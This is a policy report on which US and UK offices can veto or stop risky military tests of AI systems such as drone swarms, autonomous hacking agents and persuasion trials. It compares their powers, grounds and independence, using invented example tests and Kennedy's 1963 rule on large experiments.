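# Limits on risky military tests of AI systems, and who can veto them

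## Military AI tests and the kinds of veto

Armed forces test artificial intelligence (AI) systems before relying on them, and some of these tests can themselves cause harm. A self-steering drone can leave its test range, software built to break into computers can reach machines outside the test, and messages written to persuade can change people's opinions. The sponsor of a test is the military agency that orders or pays for it, even if another organization carries it out. Most of the published rules on such tests are American. In the United States, the sponsor usually belongs to the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War.

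A veto is the power to prevent a test in a way that the sponsor cannot lawfully ignore. Many officials read a test plan before the test goes ahead, but few can veto it. Pentagon documents make it hard to tell which ones can, because under the same documents some offices "approve" and others "concur", "coordinate" or "review". Whether any of these roles amounts to a veto depends on the kind of test, what the office may ask about it, and whom the office answers to.

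### From the laboratory to operational use

In a laboratory evaluation, engineers test an AI model on stored data or in a simulation, apart from the vehicle, weapon or network it will later control. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the Department of Defense's procedures for the operational testing of AI systems, divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on one, adjust it on another, and share a third with the testers so that both sides measure the model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth to themselves, with cases unlike those in the training data. Even then, a result holds only for the version tested, because training is partly random and the same inputs can produce different models.

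A developmental test compares the system, or a component of it, with its specification, and may involve flying or firing real hardware. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020) lists purposes for these tests, including finding the system's limitations, assessing its safety and judging whether it is ready for operational testing. The program manager, who is responsible for delivering the system, plans each test event with the test team.

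In an operational test, the people who would fight with a system try it out. Federal law, reproduced as amended in 2025 in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, defines this as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users. Each military service has an operational test agency, which reports to the head of the service under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test director) sits above these agencies, oversees realistic testing of major weapons, and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.

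A field experiment is harder to classify. It is usually a trial with real equipment, and often real troops, to learn what an immature system might be good for. The long glossary of the 2024 instruction has no entry for the term, although its entry for "live data" lists tests, training, experiments and combat as separate sources of data.

Operational use begins when a unit employs the system for its real mission. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the traditional sequence for the US Air Force, in which a system had to pass developmental and then operational testing before it reached ordinary units, and a failure sent it back a stage. American law does not require every system to follow that sequence. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, a major weapon may not go beyond a small first production run until the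 operational test director has reported on it. The same section provides for a decision to use the weapon earlier, in which case the director reports as soon as practicable afterwards.

The distinction between test and use matters because an activity's label decides which rules apply to it. Suppose that one drone makes the same flight under four different labels. If the flight is an operational test of a major program, it cannot start until the operational test director approves the plan in writing. If it is a developmental test, Congress allows the director only to advise. If it is an experiment, it may escape both sets of rules. DefenseScoop, a news site, reports that contracts for experimental uses and for research might not require testing or risk assessments, in an article that the AI Now Institute reproduces in part. That is a journalist's summary and cites no regulation, but it is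 consistent with the gap in the glossary. If the flight is part of a real mission, the decision belongs to commanders and is governed by the law of armed conflict. A sponsor who can choose the label can therefore choose many of the rules, so a reviewer should establish what the activity is before asking who can veto it.

AI makes the line between testing and use harder to draw. The National Academies committee concluded that Air Force test processes, which clearly separate developmental from operational testing, fail when testers apply them to AI. A deployed model will meet conditions absent from its training data, so engineers have to keep monitoring, retraining and retesting it after it enters service. The Pentagon's own AI manual likewise requires testing to "extend into operations and sustainment". Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, goes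 further and calls a single check before deployment "dangerously insufficient". He works for Scale AI, which builds model evaluations, but his point agrees with the committee's. If a veto holder approves a system only once, before the first run, that approval covers only the version that existed then, and later versions may be tested while the system is already in use.

The AI manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI, which writes text or code, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The general instruction on operational testing still covers weapons that contain such systems, but it has no procedures specific to these kinds of AI.

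### Good enough to prove something, or too dangerous to run

A reviewer may refuse a test because it is not good enough to show that the system works, or because it is too dangerous to run. These are separate concerns, but people often assume that a test which satisfies one also satisfies the other.

Title 10 forbids operational testing of a major program until the operational test director "approves (in writing) the adequacy of the plans", including the planned funding. A plan can be inadequate because it provides too few copies of the weapon, an unrealistic enemy or no means of collecting the data, but these grounds do not include danger to people who live near the range.

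Dangers from testing are handled through a separate process. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, test plans must consider effects on personnel and the environment, and the program manager must give the testers the relevant safety documents before any test that may affect either. These documents can include a risk acceptance, which is a named official's signed decision to proceed despite a stated remaining risk. A readiness review then covers safety certificates and hazards, along with schedules, funding and many other matters. If safety concerns arise during the operational test of a major weapon, the director must ensure that the program manager receives them in good time "for consideration". The program manager, whose job is to deliver the weapon, decides what to do about them.

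The answers to the two questions can also conflict. A test proves more when it is more realistic, and the 2024 instruction calls for extreme conditions and the full range of threats that the system may meet, from gunfire to cyberattack. Simulation is the safest way to test a weapon, but Congress does not count an assessment based only on modelling or simulation as an operational test for releasing a major weapon into full production. A conscientious reviewer of adequacy may therefore send back a plan because the test conditions are too mild. The director's signature is not evidence that somebody weighed the danger, so checking whether a risky test had proper approval means looking for separate judgments of adequacy and danger.

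### What a reviewer may do

Reviewers' powers fall on a rough scale from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What its holder may do | What the sponsor may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation right | Learn of the test beforehand and give an opinion | Run the test unchanged |
| Power to impose conditions | Require changes, such as fewer weapons or an observer on site | Run the test once it meets the conditions |
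| Power to delay | Hold up the start for a set time or until some step is complete | Run the test as planned afterwards |
| Stop authority | End a test that has already begun | Start the test, and plan another |
| Veto | Prevent the test | Change the plan, or seek a waiver where the law allows one |

A waiver is a decision by a higher authority that a requirement need not be met in a given case.

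The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction contains a clear example of a consultation right. An Under Secretary, or the civilian head of a military service, who has a "significant objection" to a basic part of a developmental test plan may brief the Deputy Secretary of Defense about it. Under the instruction, the briefing only makes the disagreement known and is not meant "to preemptively halt" the decision or the program's work. The Deputy may step in on the objector's side, but work continues in the meantime. Even officials this senior have no veto, because the decision belongs to the Deputy.

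Conditions and delays are useful because a sponsor with a tight schedule may give up a test that has become slow or expensive. The operational test director can decide how many copies of a new major weapon the Pentagon buys for operational testing, and can insist that observers attend. The duty to hand over safety papers gives testers a reason to delay a test, but only until the papers arrive. It does not by itself let them refuse a test because of what the papers contain.

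Stop authority ranks above delay because its holder can end a test for good, but it can be used only after people are already at risk. It is of little use when the harm takes seconds, or when nobody on site can tell that something has gone wrong. The 2024 instruction does not define stop authority, but it does regulate changes of plan during a test. The operational test director must agree to revisions for systems under the director's oversight, but if the test lead cannot reach the director's representatives on site before the changed event, the test lead may go ahead and inform the director afterwards. The director therefore has less control over a test in progress than over its start.

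The written approval required by Title 10 is a full veto, but only over adequacy. Because an act of the legislature sets the requirement, a ministry cannot waive it unless the act allows. A veto that rests only on a ministry's own instruction is weaker, however firm the wording, because the ministry can rewrite the instruction. For example, Pentagon officials planned as of March 2026 to revise their policies on weapons testing by the end of the year, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

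### Whom the reviewer answers to

Someone who holds a strong veto may have every reason not to use it. A veto holder's independence is therefore separate from the veto's strength, and it has four degrees.

A reviewer in the sponsor's chain of command takes orders, directly or through intermediaries, from the person who wants the test. A safety officer on the sponsor's staff is the clearest example. The services' operational test agencies are somewhat more independent because they do not work for the program manager, but the head of the service, who receives their reports, may want the weapon as much as the program manager does.

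Reviewers one step further removed from the sponsor work in the same ministry but in a different reporting chain, which joins the sponsor's only near the top. Others work in another part of government, such as a civil aviation regulator, whose minister is not responsible for the weapon. The furthest removed are outside government, such as a university committee or a company that refuses to supply its model.

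Whether a reviewer is military or civilian is a poor guide to the reviewer's independence. By law, the operational test director is a civilian and is independent of the officials who buy weapons. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation, and the director may speak to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. Yet the section of law that PolicyRisk reproduces also lets the President remove the director, provided that the President tells Congress why, and has the director make testing policy "by authority of the Secretary of Defense". The Secretary is also a civilian, and outranks every sponsor in the Pentagon. In 2025 Congress added a duty to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the system for buying weapons. The director therefore belongs to the second degree, in the same ministry as the sponsor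 but in a different chain of command.

An office that is independent on paper also needs staff who can exercise that independence. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that large staff cuts in 2025 had streamlined some of the director's processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Such an office can still lawfully veto a test, but overworked staff are more likely to miss the reason to do so.

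Congress evidently did not assume that a reviewer on a private payroll would be impartial. The operational test director may not hire someone to advise on testing a system if that person helped develop, produce or test it for the Pentagon or its contractors. The director may waive this rule by finding in writing that the adviser's impartiality is secure, and the Pentagon's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reviews each waiver.

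### Three invented tests

The following tests are invented. They serve as worked examples for the rules and methods that follow.

In Test A, a sponsor flies a swarm of 50 armed drones over a land range. The drones coordinate their movements among themselves, without a separate pilot for each. A town lies beyond the range fence.

In Test B, a sponsor runs an autonomous hacking agent, an AI program that chooses and carries out its own steps for breaking into computers. The test takes place on a cyber range, a network for testing attacks and defences, which its operators intend to keep separate from real networks.

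In Test C, a sponsor has an AI model write persuasive messages, tries them on real social media users, and measures whether the users' opinions or behaviour change. This is an information test, which is a trial of whether AI-made messages, personas or media change what people believe or do.

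## Who can refuse a test inside a defence ministry

Suppose the sponsor of Test A, the flight of 50 armed drones near a town, sends its proposal round the Pentagon. Several offices must sign something before the drones fly or before the Pentagon adopts them. Most of them review the weapon's design, the quality of the evidence, compliance with the law of war or the security of a computer network, and have no reason to consider the town.

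### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The best-known check comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The department issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 text defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or particular groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

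Test A could involve either kind of weapon, because drones that steer themselves do not necessarily choose what to attack. If an operator picks out one column of tanks and the swarm works out how to reach it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator tells the swarm to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous, because a type of target is not a particular group under the directive.

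An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Any one of them can block it by declining to sign. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both decisions. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. A later version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

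The officials can refuse on broad grounds. Before formal development, they must verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will keep to the time and area its operators intend or else break off the attack or ask for instructions, and that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. The directive's glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the officials decide what is acceptable and do not have to insist on the lowest possible risk.

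Many weapons are exempt from senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack. Defensive weapons that protect a base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or an uncrewed vehicle on operations are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, not people. The directive calls for programs to document that an exemption applies, but it does not require the three officials to agree. If a military service asks, a working group from the offices concerned will advise on whether a weapon needs review.

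The directive does not cover tests B and C, because it does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that the department saw no need to add cyber systems because other policies already governed them (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). His explanation is reasonable, but the exclusion means that a hacking agent does not go before these three officials, however much freedom it has.

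In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, calls this a loophole. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The sponsor has no right to apply for a waiver directly, which offers some protection. But one of the four officials, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, also oversees the setting of research priorities for autonomous weapons, and may want the weapon as much as the sponsor does.

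Little public evidence shows how the review works in practice. In 2019, when the policy was about seven years old, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet had to undergo it, according to Human Rights Watch. Four years later the Pentagon declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders cannot tell from this record whether the officials have ever refused a weapon.

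### Why a single test does not need senior review

The U.S. Department of Defense directive does not require the three officials to approve individual tests. Its glossary defines fielding as putting a weapon into operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". For a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering a product. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology stage. The directive does not require a sponsor to get the officials' approval to fly prototypes before that point, even if the drones are armed and choose their own targets. Once the officials have approved development at the first review, the sponsor does not have to return to them for each flight.

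Horowitz gave much the same account when the Pentagon reissued the policy. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes him as saying that the policy does not cover science and technology work, which the article describes as laboratory work, "pre-prototypes, and field experiments". This exclusion covered most of the field at the time. According to the article, even the most advanced autonomous programs, including the Air Force's drone wingmen and the Navy's uncrewed ships, were still at the science and technology stage.

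His summary is right about the approvals but too broad for the rest of the directive, whose scope includes "design, development, acquisition, testing". Its rules on safe design, operator controls and rigorous testing can therefore apply to an early flight that no senior official has approved. The military service developing the weapon has to follow those rules and is often also the sponsor.

The senior officials come closest to judging a test when they review the test plans before formal development. The plans must be adequate to establish that the weapon is reliable, given what could happen if it attacked the wrong target. An official who found them inadequate could refuse to let the weapon proceed, which would prevent the later tests. But the official would be objecting that the tests would prove too little, and the sponsor could respond by adding more tests.

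A sponsor cannot avoid the second review by calling a weapon a prototype, because the definition of fielding includes prototyping projects once units use the weapon operationally. But a series of exercises and experiments with no operational use can continue without either review.

### A directive under revision

The 2023 directive may soon be revised. On 19 May 2026 Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. Senator Joni Ernst had asked him whether the rules were keeping pace with a Pentagon group for autonomous warfare whose proposed budget was to rise from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. Michael pointed to what adversaries can now do and to lessons from the war with Iran. His examples were autonomous mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz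 and interceptors in space that would have about 90 seconds to hit a missile. He argued that different autonomous weapons carry different risks, and that the policy should reflect that and change more often.

President Trump ordered the update less than three weeks later. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" under the memorandum but keep rigorous testing, which leaves open whether the senior review will survive.

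Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon in June to question whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He also warned that an adversary might trigger accidents in weapons the Pentagon had fielded hastily, so that host countries would restrict American access to their bases.

The deadline passed, and no new directive had appeared by the end of September 2026, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report. A reviewer should therefore use the 2023 text, but first check whether it has been replaced. Yearly revisions may remove a ground for refusal that existed the year before. A Senate proposal would make the review process harder to remove by putting it into law.

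### The operational test director

If Test A is an operational test of a major program, it also needs written approval under section 4171 of Title 10 from the operational test director, whose office section 139 establishes. The 2023 directive likewise requires the director to approve test plans for autonomous weapons in major programs and in any other programs designated for the director's oversight. This requirement covers operational tests and live-fire tests of how weapons and their targets withstand damage.

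The traditional division of labour supports reading the director's veto as covering inadequate tests, not dangerous ones. In the Air Force, developmental testing "centers on safety of flight concerns", according to the National Academies committee, while operational testing looks at tactics. On this model, engineers deal with the main dangers during developmental testing, before the director's veto applies.

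Some arguments support a broader reading. Section 4171 does not define adequacy, so a director could reason that a plan is inadequate if the range is likely to halt the test before it yields any results. Pentagon policy also requires testers of autonomous weapons to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning conduct that nobody designed, such as drones in a swarm following one another in the wrong direction. A plan with no means of tracking drones that leave the group would fail that requirement, and adding one would also make the test safer. Under the directive, the director also judges whether testing gives enough confidence that failures will be rare and limited, but that judgement concerns the finished weapon in use, not the hazards of the test itself.

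These arguments let a director refuse a dangerous plan only when the danger also spoils the evidence, so the narrow reading is better. If the sponsor of Test A plans to fly all 50 drones against realistic jamming, with excellent instruments but nothing to stop a stray drone from reaching the town, the plan could still be adequate. If the sponsor instead flies five drones, each with a safety pilot ready to take over, the town is much safer, but the director may well refuse because five supervised drones reveal little about an unsupervised swarm.

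### Range commanders and weapons safety boards

The range commander is the officer most likely to refuse Test A because of the town. Range commanders control the use of their range's land and airspace and are responsible for the safety of people on and near it. They can decline to schedule a flight, require fewer drones, or insist on a device that brings down any drone that crosses a set boundary. Their safety staff can also end a flight in progress. The commander therefore has both a veto and stop authority, to be used on grounds of physical danger, judged against limits on risk to the public.

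The range commander's veto has practical weaknesses. It covers only one range, so a sponsor may look for another with more open land or a more accommodating commander. Most major American ranges belong to the military services, and the service that owns the range may also be sponsoring the weapon. Sponsors pay much of the direct cost of their tests, which gives a range some reason to keep them as customers. Range commanders also know the terrain better than they know the software. If the developers supply a poor estimate of how far a malfunctioning swarm could fly, the safety staff may draw the danger area in the wrong place.

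Weapons safety boards examine the weapon itself. The Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board reviews explosives, weapons and the systems that control them, and the Air Force's Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board does similar work for bombs and missiles. Their members ask, for example, whether a warhead could arm too early or a software fault could release a weapon. If a board objects, the program manager may have to fix the hazard or get a more senior official to sign for the remaining risk. The Army's test command has something closer to a direct veto over tests, because soldiers may not take part in one until the command issues a safety release.

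These boards know far more about explosives than about machine learning, and they might approve a drone's warhead and fuze without examining how the swarm chooses its route. They also do not have to repeat their review every time the weapon flies, even though retraining the model can change where the drones go without changing the hardware.

A recent policy makes repeat safety reviews less likely for counter-drone systems, which detect or destroy hostile drones. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services to speed up the use of these systems. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to a Pentagon announcement published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.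 Reusing a good review saves time, but someone has to decide whether retraining the AI model counts as a material change. If the program office decides, the safety board may never learn about the new model.

The same memo makes refusing a request to use a counter-drone system more work than approving one. Anyone who refuses must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and requesters must tell the Secretary's office if they have no answer after 30 days. Written reasons would help anyone checking a refusal later, but the announcement lists no matching duty to explain an approval, so an official who is unsure has an incentive to approve.

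The memo covers the use of counter-drone systems, so it does not apply to the attack drones in Test A. It also does not change the law or the existing rules on operational use. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so reviewers should check that they are using that version.

### Legal review of new weapons

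Lawyers can object to the drones in Test A, but not because of the town. The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires the head of each military service to ensure that lawyers review any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the service intends to buy or modify. They check the weapon against domestic and international law, particularly the law of war, including whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. For weapons that go to the three senior officials, lawyers must complete a preliminary review before formal development and a full review before fielding.

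If the lawyers find the weapon unlawful, the project should end, because the services may support only lawful weapons. In practice, the lawyers are more likely to attach conditions, such as a ban on using the swarm where civilians are present. They belong to the same ministry as the sponsor, and often to the same service, but their professional duties give them some independence that an ordinary staff officer lacks.

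Many other countries have a treaty obligation to carry out such reviews. Additional Protocol I of 1977 adds to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting the victims of war. Under its Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so American reviews rest on Pentagon policy rather than a treaty obligation. The United Kingdom is bound by the protocol, and its military lawyers carry out the reviews.

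Because Article 36 covers study and development, a state bound by it should begin its review early, possibly before a prototype flies. The review still assesses whether the weapon's use in war would be lawful, which doesn't determine whether testing it is safe. A lawful weapon can require a dangerous test. The article also leaves each state to decide who conducts the review and whether to publish the result.

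Retraining can make a legal review out of date, because a swarm may confuse different objects afterwards than it did when the lawyer reviewed it. Pentagon policy requires a legal review when a service intends to modify a weapon, but as with the safety boards, someone has to recognize the new model as a modification. Hegseth's memo gives reviewers of counter-drone weapons about 10 days once they have the necessary information. That may be enough for a system much like one they already know, but it leaves little time to question engineers about a new one.

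### Permission to join a military network

Before a system joins a Pentagon network, an authorizing official must accept the security risk. This official, usually a senior manager in the organization responsible for the system or network, can give full authorization, attach conditions or refuse. A temporary authorization for testing lets a system run for a limited period on a live network or with real data. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes agency heads responsible for protecting their systems, but the Pentagon's own policies set out most of the procedure.

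In Test A, an official could stop the drones from flying if their control software has to pass through a military network, because an attacker might get in through the drones or take control of them. A different official must allocate the radio frequencies and can refuse if the drones would interfere with other users. Neither official has to assess whether a drone working as designed might hit a house.

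This check matters more for Test B, whose main danger is that a hacking agent leaves the cyber range. If the range connects to a Pentagon network, the authorizing official can demand stronger separation or refuse the connection. Without such a connection, Pentagon network officials may have nothing to authorize. The sponsor and the range's operators then decide between themselves whether the separation is good enough, unless other rules apply.

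The counter-drone memo also orders a single department-wide process that would cut approval of tested systems from months to days or weeks. However, since September 2026 a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to software functions that are critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This review would catch a coding model's change to the drones' boundary controls, provided that the reviewer understood the code. The rule covers only software changes, and others still decide whether the drones fly.

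### The new organizations for autonomous warfare

Hegseth has created an office that will sponsor and test many of these weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had ordered, by memo, the appointment of a direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned systems. On 30 September he set up Project Agincourt, which is to build an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the portfolio manager's office leads the project and is responsible for developmental testing, while a separate task force for autonomous warfare is responsible for operational testing.

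Both bodies are on the sponsor's side. They can choose not to run their own tests, but the descriptions of their work give them no duty to judge other people's. The portfolio manager's office will recommend where money goes and prototype a buying process that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding. It will also coordinate counter-drone safety reviews with the counter-drone task force, so an organization that promotes these weapons will help schedule the checks on them.

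The project's two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, report directly to Hegseth (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The operational test director also reports directly to him. If the director refused to approve a test the project's leaders wanted, Hegseth would hear from both sides. He could press the director to reconsider, but for a major program he could not lawfully replace the director's written approval with his own.

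The command does not yet exist. National Law Review's article argues that the President could create it under existing law and then notify Congress, although its buying powers might need legislation. Vincent, however, reports that a new combatant command requires authorization by statute. Under an internal memo of 30 November, if Congress does not act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", but he can delegate only powers he has. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority to conduct operational tests, which would presumably give it a testing organization like those of the services.

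How the project chooses weapons may matter more than its place on the organization chart. In a letter of 19 October, West and Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. These are sensible sources of evidence, since soldiers often learn more from a hard exercise than from a staged demonstration. But competitions and exercises do not count as fielding under Directive 3000.09, or automatically as operational tests under Title 10. Unless the new policies add a check, a sponsor could gather much of the evidence for buying an armed swarm in events that need neither senior review nor the test director's approval. Range commanders and safety boards would then be the main internal protection for people nearby.

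### The United Kingdom

The British Ministry of Defence has a safety regulator, the Defence Safety Authority, with a more general power to stop dangerous activity. The ministry formed it in 2015 from its regulators for aviation, land, maritime, nuclear and explosives safety, among others. Their inspectors can issue an improvement notice, which requires a unit to correct a fault by a deadline, or a prohibition notice, which forbids an activity until the unit has dealt with the danger. If Test A took place in Britain, a prohibition notice could prevent or end the flight, and the risk to the town would be a proper reason to issue one.

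The authority's regulators set rules, grant some approvals and carry out inspections, but they do not have to sign every test plan, so they may never examine a particular flight that appears to comply. Daily responsibility belongs to senior commanders known as duty holders, who are personally accountable for risks to life in a given activity. They must stop the activity if those risks are intolerable or if practicable precautions are missing. Duty holders know their activity well, but they also want it to succeed.

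The Defence Safety Authority is separate from the commands whose activities it regulates, which makes it more independent than an American range commander whose own service sponsors the test. But it is still part of the ministry, and its powers come from a charter issued by the Secretary of State for Defence, not from an act of Parliament, so a later minister could narrow them without asking Parliament.

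AI projects must also satisfy Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the 2024 policy on dependable AI that applies across the ministry. Project teams assess the ethical, legal and safety risks, and senior officers responsible for AI oversee the work in each major part of the ministry. Riskier projects need higher-level approval, and the most serious can go to ministers. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the policy covers AI in general, so it would apply to a British version of Test B or Test C.

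Approval under JSP 936 mainly covers a project and its intended use, not each test. A minister who approves research on a hacking agent is unlikely to inspect the cabling on the cyber range. For lower-risk projects, the approving officer may belong to the organization that wants the project. The British process reviews more kinds of AI than the American directive does, but it also relies on range and safety staff to judge each test.

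### Internal powers compared

For the American offices, "policy" in the last column means that the Pentagon can change the power without Congress.

| Office | Power over a test | Ground for refusal | Independence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three senior officials under Directive 3000.09 | Veto over formal development and fielding, but not over a single test | Poor design, unacceptable risk of failure, weak test plans or illegality | Same ministry; all answer to the Secretary | Policy; the Deputy Secretary can waive it |
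| Operational test director | Veto over operational tests of major programs | Inadequate plans or funding | Same ministry, separate chain of command | Statute |
| Range commander | Veto over use of the range, and stop authority | Danger to people on or near the range | Often in the sponsor's service | Policy |
| Weapons safety boards and Army test command | Boards can require fixes; without an Army safety release, soldiers cannot take part | Hazards in the weapon | Outside the program office, usually in the same service | Policy |
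| Legal reviewers | Can block a weapon's adoption | Unlawful weapon or use | Ministry lawyers, often in the same service | Policy in the US; treaty duty for states bound by Article 36 |
| Network authorizing official | Veto over connection to a network | Unacceptable security risk | Usually in the organization responsible for the system or network | Policy, under a statutory duty to protect systems |
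| Unmanned systems portfolio manager and proposed Autonomous Warfare Command | No outside veto; they sponsor and run tests | Their own priorities | Project leaders report to the Secretary | Secretary's memos; some proposed powers may need a statute |
| UK Defence Safety Authority | Can prohibit an activity or stop it | Danger or breach of safety rules | Same ministry, separate from the commands it regulates | Ministerial charter |
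| UK approvers under JSP 936 | Can refuse an AI project | Ethical, legal or safety risk | From the sponsor's own organization up to ministers | Policy |

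## Civilian agencies and the White House

Every American office described so far belongs to the Pentagon, so the Secretary of Defense has authority over both the reviewer and the sponsor of a test. The President or Congress has occasionally given civilians outside the Pentagon a say over its tests, usually after a test had harmed or alarmed people who had no part in it. These arrangements are the closest American precedents for a civilian veto over a dangerous military test, though none was designed for AI.

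### Kennedy's rule for large experiments

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon of about 1.4 megatons about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The electromagnetic pulse knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. The explosion also left a belt of fast-moving electrons around the Earth that was stronger and lasted longer than planners had expected. The belt damaged several satellites over the following months, including Ariel 1, Britain's first.

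Meanwhile, the Pentagon was paying for Project West Ford, in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory tried to put hundreds of millions of short copper wires into orbit. The wires were meant to form a ring that would reflect military radio signals even if an enemy disrupted ordinary long-distance radio. Astronomers in several countries protested that the ring would spoil their observations. The first attempt, in 1961, failed because the wires did not spread out. The second succeeded in May 1963, and most of the wires fell out of orbit within a few years, much as the project's scientists had predicted.

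On 17 April 1963, about three weeks before the second launch, President Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 235, *Large-Scale Scientific or Technological Experiments with Possible Adverse Environmental Effects*. It mentions neither project, but it covers both harm that the planners had underestimated and harm that outsiders feared and the sponsor denied.

Kennedy's procedure first required the head of any agency planning a large experiment that might have "significant or protracted effects" on the physical or biological environment to tell the President's science adviser. The notice had to come early enough for the government to change, postpone or cancel the experiment. The agency also had to give the adviser a detailed written evaluation of the experiment's importance and possible direct and indirect effects.

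The science adviser then checked that somebody had properly weighed the need for the experiment against the possible damage, and recommended a decision to the President. If he lacked the information to judge, he could ask the sponsor for more studies or carry out an independent one. The option of an independent study was valuable because a reviewer who sees only the sponsor's calculations is likely to repeat the sponsor's mistakes. For example, an adviser who relied on the official forecast for Starfish Prime would have expected a weaker radiation belt than the one the test produced.

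Only the President could approve or veto an experiment that might have significant or protracted adverse effects. Such an experiment could "not be conducted without my prior approval", so a sponsor who received no answer had to wait. The science adviser had a right to be consulted and some power to delay an experiment by holding back his recommendation until a study was complete.

The rule also covered experiments that by their nature could lead to "domestic or foreign allegations" of serious environmental effects, even if the sponsor was confident they would prove unfounded. West Ford is the obvious example. The provision protected the government from diplomatic embarrassment and also stopped a sponsor from avoiding review by deciding that its critics were wrong. The rule still relied on sponsors to report their own experiments, and Kennedy did not tell anyone to look for unreported ones.

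Paragraph 6 set a different procedure for experiments with "major national security implications", such as nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The sponsor had to notify the National Security Adviser as well as the science adviser and send both its evaluation. The National Security Adviser then chose the review procedure case by case. The paragraph did not remove the need for the President's approval, so it is best read as changing only who organized the review. Even so, an official whose main concern was security could decide how much the scientists contributed. Many large military experiments could plausibly qualify, which makes the paragraph a serious weakness in a rule meant to restrain the military. Kennedy's example soon became obsolete, because a treaty signed that August banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

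Kennedy wanted agencies to explain approved experiments to the public early and widely, as far as national security allowed. The government could consult the National Academy of Sciences or international scientific bodies about effects beyond American territory. But the memorandum was confidential at first, so outsiders could not use it to check whether the government followed its own rules.

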